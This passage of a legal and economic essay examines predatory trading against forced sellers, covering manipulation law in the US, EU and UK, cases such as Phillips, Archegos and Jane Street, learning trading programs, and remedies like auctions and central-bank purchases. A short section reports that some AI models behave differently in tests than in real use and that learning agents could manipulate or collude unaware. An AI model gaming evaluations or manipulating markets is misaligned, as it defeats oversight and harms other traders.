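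The last version would replace the scheduled seller with one like Alder, which sells only if the price breaches its margin limit. Researchers could compare a program that starts with no knowledge, a program that has already learned to prey on existing forced sales, and a language model that has read about predatory trading. For the language model, they should change the names and numbers so that it can't repeat a published example. If the second program were the only one to push Alder into a margin call, learning to exploit forced sales would have led it to cause them.

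## When exploiting distress becomes unlawful manipulation

Neither American nor European law has a rule against predatory trading as such. Birch can legally sell shares because it thinks Alder is about to sell, even if it hopes that Alder goes bankrupt. It breaks the law only if it does something more, such as misusing confidential information or misleading other traders. The law is less clear on whether Birch may use honest sales to push Alder into a margin call.

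### Predators and manipulators

Brunnermeier and Pedersen separate predators from manipulators by the source of their profit but add that the two partly overlap. A simple way to sort cases is to ask what a trader would have earned if its own orders hadn't moved the price.

Birch made $5 million by selling 500,000 shares ahead of Alder's forced sale. If Birch's orders had not moved the price, it would have sold the shares at $92 and bought them back after Alder's sale pushed the price down to $82, for the same profit. Birch's price impact cost Alder money without adding to Birch's profit, so its trading was purely predatory.

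The answer changes when Birch sells 800,000 shares to set off Alder's margin call. Birch still profits from Alder's selling, but it first has to move the price with its own orders, as a manipulator does. Without that price move, there would be no margin call and no profit.

The law doesn't follow the economists' distinction between predation and manipulation, as corners show. A trader who corners a market controls so much of an asset that short sellers, who have to buy it back, must pay that trader's price. The profit comes from forced buying, so a corner is a form of predation, but it is also one of the oldest forms of manipulation and a felony under the US Commodity Exchange Act.

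### The American tests

For shares and other securities, the main prohibition is section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which bans manipulative and deceptive devices. Rule 10b-5, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), specifically bans schemes to defraud and false statements. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that negligence isn't enough for a violation. Appeals courts generally accept recklessness as well as intent.

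Section 9(a)(2) of the same act, which is more specific, prohibits a series of trades that raises or lowers a security's price if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell it. Read literally, this describes Birch's raid on Alder fairly well, because Birch lowers the price so that Alder will sell. Birch could reply that "inducing" means tempting people with a false picture of the market, and that a margin call compels Alder to sell without deceiving it.

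Futures and currencies come under the Commodity Exchange Act. To prove price manipulation, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has to show four things:

- The trader was able to influence the price.
- The price was artificial.
- The trader caused the artificial price.
- The trader specifically intended to cause it.

If Alder held futures instead of shares, the first and third requirements would be easy to show against Birch. The fourth, intent, would depend on messages and other records. The second, an artificial price, would be the hardest to show. Courts describe such a price as one that doesn't reflect legitimate supply and demand, but Birch's sales are real supply, and its buyers get what they paid for. If the sales are illegitimate only because of Birch's motive, the second requirement adds nothing to the fourth.

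The CFTC doesn't have to prove an artificial price under its Rule 180.1, which it modelled on Rule 10b-5 and which covers reckless as well as intentional conduct. Congress also banned spoofing in 2010, defining it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, so a spoofer is liable even if the price never moves.

### Can honest trades be manipulative?

American courts have differed on whether real trades can be manipulation. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a finding of manipulation against brokers who had propped up a share price with real purchases. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt*, decided the same year, another appeals court found no manipulation by a lender that had sold a company's shares short when a lower price would entitle it to more shares in repayment of its loan. The court reasoned that the lender hadn't put false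 information into the market.

Fischel and Ross (1991) argue in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* that only the trader's intent distinguishes a manipulative trade from an ordinary one, and that the law should leave such trades alone. They also expect manipulation by real trades to usually fail, since a trader who pushes a price down tends to push it back up when buying. This second argument is good for a market with no one in distress, but it applies less well to Birch's raid, because the margin call makes Alder sell too.

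The case of Neil Phillips, a British hedge fund manager, comes close to a raid. His fund owned an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand before the option expired. When the rate was just above that level, the fund bought more than $700 million worth of rand until the rate fell through it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The trades were real, but Phillips had told the bank employee who handled his orders that he aimed to trade through that level, and a jury convicted him of commodities fraud. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the conviction in *United States v. Phillips* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal (Lambert, 2026, *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*).

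Phillips deliberately traded through a known trigger, as Birch would. But the trigger was in his own contract, so the payment was due as soon as the rate crossed it. Birch has no contract with Alder and would earn nothing until Alder sold and Birch bought back. A court could treat that difference as irrelevant, but *Phillips* doesn't require it to.

In *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021), the Second Circuit let investors pursue a civil manipulation claim involving forced trading. Credit Suisse had issued notes that lost value when the price of certain volatility futures rose. The investors alleged that the bank knew that it and other issuers would have to buy those futures after a turbulent day and that their buying would nearly wipe out the notes. They also alleged that it sold more notes beforehand to make the losses worse. The court accepted that ordinary hedging trades can be manipulative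 if the trader intends them to be. That supports a claim against Birch, but the court was deciding only whether the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed, and the investors had also accused the bank of misleading them.

Manipulation cases are hard to win. *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (Beville and Rahill, 2025) describes the difficulty of showing that a price didn't reflect legitimate supply and demand, especially when the effect was brief or other trading obscured it. Both problems would arise in a forced sale, because the price recovers after overshooting and the victim's own selling causes much of the fall.

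Crypto traders sometimes argue that they may do anything a platform's code doesn't block. Avraham Eisenberg made this argument after driving up the price of the MNGO token in 2022 and borrowing about $110 million against his position on Mango Markets. A judge threw out his convictions, partly because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. However, WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged his trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's code allowed. A trader who triggers a liquidation on Hyperliquid by trading elsewhere could therefore not defend those trades by relying on Hyperliquid's rules alone.

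### The European and British tests

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation focuses more on effects. Under Article 12, a trade or order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures, or is likely to secure, the price at an abnormal or artificial level. The United Kingdom kept this text after leaving the EU. Neither test mentions intent, and in *Winterflood Securities v. FSA* (2010), the English Court of Appeal held that Britain's earlier market-abuse rules didn't require a manipulative purpose either.

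The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011, in a case about the Dutch trading firm IMC Securities, that the price need not stay abnormal for long, so Birch couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the price soon recovered. Article 12 also covers automated orders that give a misleading signal by starting or worsening a trend, and traders who use a dominant position over supply or demand to fix prices. The rule on dominant positions covers corners and, since it mentions demand as well as supply, might also cover a few solvent buyers who together held back their bids until a distressed trader gave in.

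A test based only on a trade's effects would cover too much. Alder's own forced sale, for example, lowers the price for reasons unrelated to the company. Article 12 offers a defence to traders who had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice, but regulators have accepted very few practices. Much therefore depends on the words "abnormal" and "artificial", which the regulation doesn't define. In practice, motive still matters, because the European Commission's list of warning signs describes several forms of manipulation by the trader's intent, including entering orders to start a trend and then trading against it at a better price. Serious cases can also be crimes, for which prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind.

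Birch's raid would probably be manipulation under these rules. It pushes the shares from $100 to $92 without any news, and Birch would struggle to give a reason for selling 800,000 of them other than the effect on Alder. Selling alongside a forced sale that has already begun is much harder to call manipulation, because those sales reflect Birch's honest view that the price is about to fall.

### Confidential knowledge of distress

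How a trader learned of the forced sale can matter more than what it did next, and here American and European law differ sharply.

In the United States, trading on secret information is generally unlawful only if the trader, or the person who passed it on, breached a duty. Investors tested this rule in court after the March 2021 collapse of Archegos, a $36 billion firm that invested one man's fortune and had borrowed heavily from banks to bet on a few stocks. Investors in those stocks accused Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley of using their knowledge of Archegos's troubles to sell billions of dollars' worth of shares before everyone else, according to Stempel of Reuters. They believed the banks had avoided billions in losses at their expense, according to Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Limits Insider Trading Liability for Prime Brokers*.

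In September 2025, the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of these claims without deciding whether the banks had done what the investors alleged. As O'Melveny explains, the banks dealt with Archegos at arm's length, and a client can't create a duty of confidence just by sharing a secret. The result might be different if a lender had agreed to keep a borrower's position confidential and not to trade on it, so a fund worried about its lenders has good reason to put those promises in the contract.

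Under the Market Abuse Regulation, information can be inside information even if nobody owes anyone a duty. It must be precise, not public, and likely to affect prices significantly if it became public. Knowledge that a fund must sell $10 billion of a few stocks by Friday could easily qualify, and a banker who learned it at work would then be barred from trading on it. The exceptions include one for meeting obligations that arose before the trader had the information, so a lender wouldn't always have to hold collateral while it lost value. Even so, a trade that a bank could lawfully make in New York could be insider dealing in Paris or London.

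The SEC's case against Morgan Stanley shows how the law treats leaks about a coming block sale, although many such sales are voluntary. Between 2018 and 2021, shareholders asked the bank to bid for large blocks of stock and to keep their plans secret. Pawan Passi, who ran the desk, and a subordinate told selected investors anyway. According to the SEC (2024), the bank expected these investors to "pre-position" by selling the stock short. If it then bought the block, it reduced its own risk by giving them some of the shares to cover their shorts. Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million, including an $83 million penalty, and Passi paid $250,000.

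The investors sold first and then bought from the block, much as some traders did around the oil fund's rolls. Whether this hurt the shareholders overall depends on whether the early selling cost them more than the later buying saved them. The SEC didn't need to settle that, because it charged fraud, not manipulation, on the grounds that the bank had promised secrecy and broken its promise. It also found that Morgan Stanley had failed to enforce the barriers meant to keep such information from its other traders.

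A dealer may also pre-hedge, which means trading for itself before a client's order arrives to reduce the risk of taking the order on. Pre-hedging can help the client if the dealer then offers a better price, or hurt the client if it moves the market first. FINRA's block-trade rule allows trading to facilitate the client's order. In the EU, a client's pending order can be inside information, but the European Securities and Markets Authority decided in 2023 that the risks of pre-hedging didn't justify a ban. The boundary is hard to enforce even in extreme cases. A jury convicted Mark Johnson of HSBC of fraud over purchases of pounds ahead of a client's $3.5 billion currency order. The Second Circuit voided the conviction in 2025, after the Supreme Court had rejected one of the two legal theories behind it.

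### Six ways to exploit another trader

The table shows how these rules apply to six kinds of conduct, assuming the trader makes no false statements and, except in the third row, uses no confidential information.

| Conduct | Whose price impact pays? | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling after public news of distress | The victim's | Lawful | Lawful |
| Inferring a sale from order flow | The victim's | Lawful | Usually lawful, but sending orders to uncover other people's orders is a warning sign |
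| Using a lender's confidential knowledge | The victim's | Unlawful if it breaches a duty | Probably insider dealing if the information is precise and would move the price |
| Selling to trip a known liquidation level | The victim's, set off by the trader's own | Disputed; the case is strongest with proof of intent | Probably manipulation |
| Spoofing | The trader's own, through a false signal | Unlawful | Unlawful |
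| Cornering a short seller | The victim's | Unlawful if intentional | Unlawful if the trader abuses a dominant position |

Most of the evidence from real forced sales falls in the first three rows. The Chicago floor traders who bought ahead of LTCM belong in the second row if, as Cai suggests, they guessed from what they saw in the pit. The brokers' clients in Barbon and colleagues' study may belong in the third, depending on what the brokers told them. The campaign against the bitcoin short in March 2025 belongs in the fourth, except that it involved buying instead of selling.

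### The case against Jane Street

India's case against Jane Street, an American trading firm, shows how a regulator tries to prove manipulation from trading records alone, though it involves no forced seller. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) made its allegations in a July 2025 interim order, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The allegations concern days when options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks, were about to expire.

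SEBI alleges that on 15 of those days, Jane Street bought the banks' shares and futures aggressively in the morning, which held up the index. While option prices were distorted, it took a much larger position in options that would gain if the index fell. It sold the shares and futures later in the day. On three other days, it allegedly traded heavily towards the close to move the level at which its options would settle.

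On January 17, 2024, trading in Bank Nifty options was 353 times as large as trading in the 12 stocks in the index, after adjusting for the options' sensitivity to the index. A small move in the shares could therefore be worth far more in options than it cost to produce. Over the 18 days, Jane Street made 44.7 billion rupees on the options and lost 2.0 billion on the shares and futures.

Without a message like Phillips's, SEBI inferred intent from the pattern of trades, arguing that nobody would repeatedly make such large, loss-making trades except to move the index. It also relied on a February 2025 warning in which the exchange told Jane Street to avoid large positions and certain trading patterns. SEBI alleges that the firm went back to moving the close in May.

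Jane Street denies manipulation. It calls the trades index arbitrage, which means buying in one market and selling in another when related prices drift apart. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports that the firm also points to earlier inquiries by the exchange and the regulator. *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports its lawyer's argument that the index stocks rose when it was selling. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a stock can rise despite heavy selling if others are buying more. The relative size of the firm's positions seems more important. An arbitrageur usually holds roughly matching positions in the two markets, but SEBI alleges that Jane Street's options position was much larger than its position in the other market.

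The tribunal hearing the appeal has not yet reached the main question. Jane Street deposited the alleged gains of 48.4 billion rupees (about $503 million), and SEBI lifted its trading ban, but by early October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. Jane Street wants more records, including order logs with details of its counterparties. Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026) reports that SEBI said the firm should explain its trades instead, and that the order would probably not stand if the explanation were satisfactory. On October 21, the tribunal reserved its decision on the records, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI says it is still investigating.

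### When nobody meant to prey

Suppose a learning trader does what Birch did, and nobody at the firm intended predation. A program isn't a legal person, so a court would look at what the firm and its staff intended, knew or ignored.

The most common kind of predation, selling ahead of a sale inferred from public data, is lawful even for a person who hopes to ruin Alder, so a learning agent's lack of intent makes no difference there. Its lack of intent is a problem only for conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it deliberately, such as the conduct in the last three rows of the table.

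Under the CFTC's four-part test for manipulation, someone must have acted with the "purpose or conscious object" of causing an artificial price, as the CFTC put it in a 1982 case, *Indiana Farm Bureau*. If a program learns to set off margin calls but its engineers asked only for profit, nobody had that purpose. The spoofing case against Michael Coscia included evidence of intent that would be missing here. His trades were automated too, but the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would act as decoys. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017.

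Recklessness is easier to prove. If a firm's own tests showed its program pushing simulated funds into margin calls, and the firm deployed it anyway, a court might well call that reckless. A firm that never ran such tests would be harder to prove reckless, which gives firms a reason not to test. A warning from an exchange also helps the regulator, because a firm that leaves the program running after a complaint about its trading pattern can no longer plead ignorance.

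SEBI's method of inferring intent from trades would work poorly for a learning trader, for two reasons. First, exploration consists of trades that have no economic rationale on their own, so a program may appear to be manipulating the market when it isn't. Second, SEBI's counsel argued that the burden was on Jane Street to explain its strategy. A firm whose strategy is encoded in the weights of a neural network may be unable to explain it, even if the firm has done nothing wrong.

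A program is easier to examine than a person in one respect, because a regulator can run it thousands of times in a simulator, whereas nobody can rerun Phillips's night without his orders. To test for spoofing, the regulator could measure how often the program cancels an order just as somebody is about to accept it. To test for raids, it could switch off the program's price impact and see whether the strategy is still profitable. Birch's raid on Alder would fail that test. The program that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained to make round trips should fail too, unless a quirk in its reward caused its trades.

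Under the European tests, the firm could be fined even if nobody intended to manipulate the market, because Article 12 applies to the effect of its orders. Prosecutors would still struggle to bring a criminal case without proof of intent. So the gap in liability for learning traders is widest in American price-manipulation cases and in criminal law generally.

The law would be harder to apply to predators that learn to hold back together. Dou and colleagues describe their trading programs as "unaware" of colluding. Competition law usually requires an agreement or some contact between firms, and here there would be none. If several firms bought similar programs from one supplier, a lawyer might argue that the supplier had coordinated the firms, but they may not know who else bought them.

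### Are existing duties enough?

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* that self-learning programs could discover manipulation or tacit collusion on their own, and that intent and causation would be hard to prove because the programs are "black boxes". In their view, this undermines both liability and deterrence, so lawmakers need to reform the liability rules and the way regulators supervise such programs. In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, Fletcher (2021) makes the related argument that American law should focus more on the harm algorithms do to markets.

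The opposing view is that firms already answer for their programs. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems, make sure they can't be used for market abuse, and be able to cancel all their orders at once. In Britain, senior managers are personally accountable for the areas they run. The Bank of England acknowledged in April 2025 that manipulation might emerge without a manager intending it or knowing about it, and pointed to these conduct and accountability rules as existing safeguards. The Financial Conduct Authority said the same year that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. In the United States, CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that the law applies whatever technology they use. The Bank's view may be shifting, since Banking Exchange has reported a warning from the Bank that AI agents could need new rules.

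Existing duties make it fairly clear who is responsible for what a trading program does, but much less clear what the program must not do. A firm can't escape responsibility by saying that its program acted alone, any more than it could by blaming a junior trader. A manager has to take reasonable steps to prevent manipulation, but if lawyers can't agree whether selling to trip a margin call is manipulation, the manager doesn't know what to test for.

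Monitoring live trades wouldn't fill the gap either. An exchange that looked at Birch's orders would see a firm that sold short, bought back a little later and made a profit, as successful short sellers routinely do. To recognise a raid, the exchange would need to know Alder's margin limit, which usually only Alder and its bank know.

The reformers' approach also has a problem, because liability based on harm alone would cover far more than manipulation. It would include selling ahead of a sale that was already certain, which is lawful today even if the trader planned every step. It would be odd to punish only programs for this, but a rule that also punished people would outlaw predatory trading in general. That rule would have to distinguish predators from traders who sell early, buy back during the forced sale, and may leave the seller no worse off.

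### What would settle it

For human traders, the most useful ruling would come from a case with Birch's facts, in which the trader used real short sales, made no false statements and had no confidential information, but left clear evidence that it wanted to set off a margin call. An American appeals court would have to decide whether forcing somebody to sell counts as "inducing" a sale under section 9(a)(2), or whether the law requires deception. If Alder held futures, the court would also have to decide whether real sales can make a price artificial. A European court could usefully rule on when a price is abnormal if all the trades were made with real money.

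Such a ruling would still leave the legal status of learning traders unclear in the United States, because it would probably depend on the defendant's intent. A two-part rule could work better. The first part would prohibit a firm from making trades that force another trader to liquidate if the firm would have had no reason to make them without their effect on the price. It would allow Alder's forced sale, because Alder needs the cash, and it would allow genuine hedges. The second part would make a firm liable in civil cases for what its program does, unless the firm had tested the program with its price impact switched on and off and acted on the results.

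This rule would have gaps. Suppose bad news is about to take Alder's shares from $100 to $95 anyway. Birch sells 800,000 shares short, and its selling pushes the price low enough to trigger the margin call. Even without moving the price, Birch would have earned $4 million from the news, so it had a reason to trade and would escape the first part of the rule, although it caused the forced sale. A regulator could instead ask how much of the selling made sense without the price impact, but the answer would depend on the simulator, which the firm would have built.

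## Ways to limit predatory trading and what each would cost

Even if courts treated Birch's raid on Alder as manipulation, most predatory trading would stay lawful. Trading firms, exchanges, distressed institutions and central banks can limit it in other ways. Nearly all of these measures also discourage some trades that help forced sellers or correct wrong prices, and some steady the price without raising more money for the seller.

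### Penalties, speed limits and position limits

A firm could lower its program's reward by c for every share the program sells during a forced sale. In the two-trader example, selling n shares early gains the program 8n − n²/2, so with the charge its reward is

8n − n²/2 − cn.

This is highest at n = 8 − c. The lowest price rises from 100 to 100 + c, and the seller receives 864 + c²/2.

| Charge per share | Shares the program sells | Overshooting | Seller's receipts | Firm's profit from predation |
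|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 864 | 32 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 866 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 872 | 24 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 882 | 14 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 896 | 0 |

A charge of 4 halves the predatory selling but gives the distressed trader back only a quarter of the 32 it lost, because the program drops its latest sales first, when the trader has few shares left to sell at the lower price. The charge exists only in the program's reward, so nobody pays it, but the firm's trading profit falls by exactly as much as the distressed trader gains. To stop the predatory selling altogether, the charge has to match the price impact of the entire forced sale (8 points here), which a firm rarely knows in advance.

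A speed limit helps the seller more. If the program can sell only half as fast as the distressed trader, it again sells four shares, but it spreads them over the whole sale instead of selling them at the start. The seller gets 880 instead of 872. This advantage disappears if the program has enough advance notice to start selling first.

Limits on how much a trader may own can backfire. In the earlier market where three traders each held 4 shares and could hold 10, the two solvent traders bought from the start and the distressed one received 468. If a regulator lowered the limit to 7, each trader would hold 57% of the limit, above the 50% at which predation begins. The solvent traders would then sell before buying, and the distressed trader would receive 448.5. Limiting only short positions avoids this problem but doesn't restrain a predator that sells shares it already owns.

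A charge on selling also discourages firms from buying a distressed trader's shares to resell later. In the example where prices recover as soon as selling stops, Birch bought 400,000 of Alder's shares on the first day and sold them over the next four, which raised the price Alder received from $82 to $86 a share. With a charge of $5 a share, Birch would buy only 200,000, and Alder would get $84 a share, or $2 million less in total. The same charge would stop a program from selling a share that it correctly estimated to be $4 too expensive, so the price would stay too high for longer.

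### Why one firm can't do much alone

The firm could avoid most of these costs by penalising only predatory sales, but it would have to tell which sales are predatory. Its program might also sell into a falling market because of bad news, to hedge another position, or to get rid of shares it bought from the distressed trader an hour earlier, and those orders look the same as predatory ones. Hall concedes that his own distinction between value traders and traders like Flo is less clear in practice. If one in four similar-looking price falls comes from a forced sale, as in the earlier estimate, a penalty for selling into such falls would be misplaced three times out of four.

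Predators' buying back is more distinctive than their earlier selling, but penalising it would probably make matters worse. A program that had already sold would delay buying, which would keep the price low for longer.

Restraint by a single firm can even hurt the distressed trader. In the three-trader example, both solvent traders sell 2 shares and then buy back while the distressed trader is still selling, and the distressed trader receives 598.2. If one solvent trader adopts a rule against trading until a forced sale is over and the price has settled, the other no longer has to hurry to buy back. If that rival sells at the distressed trader's pace throughout the sale, the price falls to 105.3 instead of 110, and the distressed trader receives 590.2, which is 8 less. The restrained firm pays 4 more for its final position, and its rival pays 12 less.

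The firms could agree to hold back from predatory selling, but competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing on when to sell. A regulator could impose the same penalty on every firm, but it would be no better than the firms at telling which sales are predatory.

### Testing a program against simulated distress

Testing trading programs in simulation is easier than policing live trades, because the tester decides which institutions are in distress. Hall wants firms to test deep-learning programs in simulated markets with other learning agents. He also wants them to search for stress scenarios that make a program misbehave, since a neural network may react very differently to two similar situations. The tests should look for hidden goals that would lead a program to amplify shocks. Firms would have to repeat the tests, because a program can forget what it learned and other agents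 can change how it behaves.

A program could pass such tests and still prey on distressed traders in a real market. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) refers to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests and in real use. Hall wants firms to check that a program values following the rules, not just avoiding detection. The test could also teach the program predation, but a firm can reduce that risk by switching off learning during the test and keeping the results out of later training.

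Hall also says trading programs need stop-loss limits, close human oversight and a kill switch. A stop-loss limit helps a distressed trader if it forces a short seller to buy back, but it can also force the distressed trader's helper to sell too. Cedar bought Alder's shares at an average of $89.50 and the price fell to $87, a loss of almost 3%. A 2% limit would have made Cedar sell the shares it was buying. Hall warns that similar stop-loss rules at many firms can make them all sell at once.

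A kill switch has a similar problem. If someone switches off the program in the two-trader example just after it sells its eight shares, nobody buys them back and the price stays at 100 instead of recovering to 110.

### Halting trade and holding an auction

An exchange can stop continuous trading, collect orders from everyone and execute them all at one price. Brunnermeier and Pedersen study such a batch auction in their Proposition 9. The distressed traders sell everything in the auction, and ordinary trading then resumes. Predators no longer sell, because they can't get the higher prices along the way down. Each of the I_p predators instead bids for

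(I_p − 1)/I_p × (x̄ − x)

shares, where x is what it holds and x̄ is the most it can hold.

With one predator, this formula gives zero. In the two-trader example, the long-term investors therefore have to buy all eight of the distressed trader's shares. The auction clears at 108, and overshooting falls from 10 points to 2. The predator then buys its two extra shares as the price rises to 110, paying an average of 109 each. If it had bid for them in the auction, it would have paid 110 each.

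The seller still gets only 8 × 108 = 864, the same as under predation. It sells all its shares at 108 in the auction, which is also its average price in continuous trading, where it sells the first shares near 116 and the last near 100. The predator's gain of 32 goes to the long-term investors, who buy the shares more cheaply than they would in a secret sale.

More competition doesn't change this much. The table applies Proposition 9 to the earlier examples.

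| Predators | Overshooting in continuous trading | Overshooting with an auction | Sellers' receipts in continuous trading | Sellers' receipts with an auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 864.0 | 864.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 598.2 | 597.3 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 603.8 | 602.1 |
| 18 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 605.1 | 603.7 |

The auction could still protect other traders. A fund that would receive a margin call at 105 survives if the price never drops below 108 but fails if it drops to 100. The auction would also help the seller if the pause attracted new buyers, a possibility the model leaves out. In the two-trader example, outside bids for four more shares would raise the auction price to 112 and the seller's receipts to 896, the same as in a secret sale.

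Real circuit breakers halt trading only after the price has fallen. Suppose the halt comes when the distressed trader and the predator have each sold three shares. The price is then 110, and the auction for the remaining five shares clears at 105. The price overshoots by 5 points, so the late halt loses much of its benefit, and the seller again receives 864.

During a halt, a fund with a margin call can't raise cash, and other traders can't adjust their hedges or see a current price. Traders who expect a halt may also sell early to avoid being stuck. A halt also doesn't guarantee a calmer market. The language-model agents in the experiment described earlier deepened a simulated crash even though trading halted twice.

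### Limits on short selling

The up-tick rule, an early American attempt to stop bear raids, banned short sales while the price was falling. Brunnermeier and Pedersen credit it to Joe Kennedy, the first head of the SEC, who said he knew about such raids firsthand. In their model, such a ban stops predators that own few shares, which reduces overshooting and raises the seller's proceeds.

The effect of a ban on short selling depends on how many shares the predator owns. In the two-trader example with a head start, the predator gains 144 if it can sell short and 64 if it can sell only its own eight shares. If both traders start at the same time, the ban changes nothing because the predator never sells short.

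The SEC abolished the rule in 2007 and introduced a narrower one in 2010, which restricts short selling in a share after its price has fallen 10% in a day. The restriction would come too late for Alder, whose margin call comes at about $94, because Birch's short sales lower the price from $100 to only $92. A rule triggered by a smaller fall would apply during the raid, but it would also apply on many ordinary days.

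Restricting short selling keeps some bad news out of prices and removes future buyers, since short sellers have to buy the shares back later. Past bans don't seem to have made banks safer in general, though Spain's 2011 ban may have been an exception. A trader can also avoid a ban by selling futures or buying options that gain when the share price falls.

### Keeping positions out of sight

Predators need to know who has to sell, so Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that a fund is safer if it discloses only the general characteristics of its portfolio, or discloses its individual positions after a delay. They report that London market makers wanted to keep the right to delay reporting large trades so that they could reduce their exposure before others traded against them.

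Delaying disclosure protects a recent trade better than an old position. If a fund builds and sells a position within a month, the next monthly report comes too late to help a predator. But last month's report is still a good guide to what a fund will have to sell if it has owned the same bonds for a year. Aggregation helps with old positions, because a fund can disclose that it owns $5 billion of corporate bonds without naming the companies.

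Secrecy makes it harder for lenders to see how risky a fund is, and for investors to see that many funds own the same assets. Someone who trades with a market maker during a reporting delay may pay a price that doesn't yet reflect a large sale. Cespa and Vives also found that hiding order flow makes it harder for other firms to step in as buyers.

When information has to be disclosed, Brunnermeier and Pedersen recommend giving it to as many traders as possible, since more predators compete harder to buy the assets back. Evidence from real forced sales is consistent with this, as sellers seemed to do worst when only a few people knew.

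### What a fund can do before and during a forced sale

The surest protection is not having to sell. If Alder had held about $8.3 million of its $100 million in assets as cash, it could have repaid enough of its loan to stay at the 15% margin requirement when the shares fell to $92. But it would have earned a lower return on that 8% of its assets in every year without a crisis. Brunnermeier and Pedersen add that funds whose investors can withdraw at any time should hold assets that are easier to sell. They also advise funds to keep their risk rules confidential and flexible so that others can't work out when they will sell, though a flexible rule is easier for a fund's own managers to ignore.

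Large hedge funds also spread their business over several banks and brokers, so each sees only part of the portfolio. This limits the information any one of them could exploit, but each bank may lend too much because it can't see the other loans. A fund that needs a temporary loan may still have to show a new lender everything it owns.

If a sale is unavoidable, the fund can try to sell the whole position to one buyer. Alder receives an average of only $82 a share on the market after Birch has sold ahead of it. A private buyer who paid $85 would leave Alder $3 million better off and keep the shares off the market. But every firm that Alder approaches learns about the sale, and a firm that loses the bidding can start selling short. Bidders can promise secrecy, but Morgan Stanley's block-trading desk repeatedly broke such promises.

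A clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a trade, has a more formal procedure for taking over the positions of a member that fails. It usually hedges the positions first and then auctions them to the surviving members. These members share the losses if the auction goes badly, so a member that drives down the price risks paying for part of the damage. The clearing house can strengthen this incentive by using the lowest bidders' contributions first to cover the losses.

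Auction results depend on how many members can bid. In 2008, the London clearing house LCH disposed of Lehman Brothers' interest-rate swaps, which covered about $9 trillion, without using other members' money. When a Norwegian power trader defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing in 2018, only a handful of members took part in the auction, and the loss used up about €107 million of the members' shared fund. Opening an auction to more bidders should improve the price, as the funds in the Askin case argued when Merrill Lynch left out its institutional customers. But more firms also learn what is for sale, so the clearing house should hedge as much as it can before inviting them.

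### Rescues and emergency purchases

A rescue prevents the forced sale. In the example with six traders, D's losses can bring down A, B and C, so saving D protects all four. Brunnermeier and Pedersen say that even an effort to coordinate the traders may be enough, as when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought LTCM's lenders together in 1998. Coordination works better against a panic than against predators, because predators profit from the selling.

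A central bank can also buy the assets itself, as the Bank of England did in 2022. On September 23, the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the prices of its bonds, known as gilts, fell sharply. Many pension funds had invested in long-term gilts with borrowed money. As prices fell, the funds had to provide more collateral, so they sold gilts to raise cash, which lowered prices further.

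On September 28, the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day until October 14. The yield on 30-year gilts fell by about one percentage point that day. The Bank ended the purchases on schedule after spending £19.3 billion, less than a third of the maximum, and by mid-January it had sold the gilts at a profit. This is good evidence that a credible buyer can stop a spiral of forced selling. The Bank didn't need to know whether anyone was preying on the pension funds, and the episode isn't evidence that anyone was.

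The two-trader example shows why such purchases discourage predators. If a public buyer takes each share as the distressed trader sells it, the forced sale no longer lowers the price, so the predator gains nothing by selling first. The price stays at 116 and the distressed trader receives 928 for its eight shares. But if the public buyer has promised to resell them all the next day, the predator can prey on the public buyer instead. The Bank of England avoided this by selling its gilts as buyers asked for them, without committing to a fixed timetable.

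The main objection is moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when others will bear the losses. A seller who receives 928 gets more than the 896 a secret sale would bring. If Alder expected that kind of help, it might raise its leverage from five to six. A 2% fall in the share price would then trigger a margin call, compared with 5.9% before. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that expecting help also makes traders more willing to buy underpriced assets in normal times, which is a benefit, but they accept that it could encourage bad risk-taking too.

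A central bank can reduce moral hazard by paying less for the shares. If it bought the eight shares privately at 108 each, the seller would receive 864, as it would under predation. The market price would remain at 116, so the central bank would protect other traders without rewarding the one that had borrowed too much. Regulators can also set stricter safety requirements afterwards. In March 2023, the Financial Policy Committee recommended that the funds through which pension schemes had borrowed be able to withstand a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. That requires them to hold more collateral, which lowers their returns.

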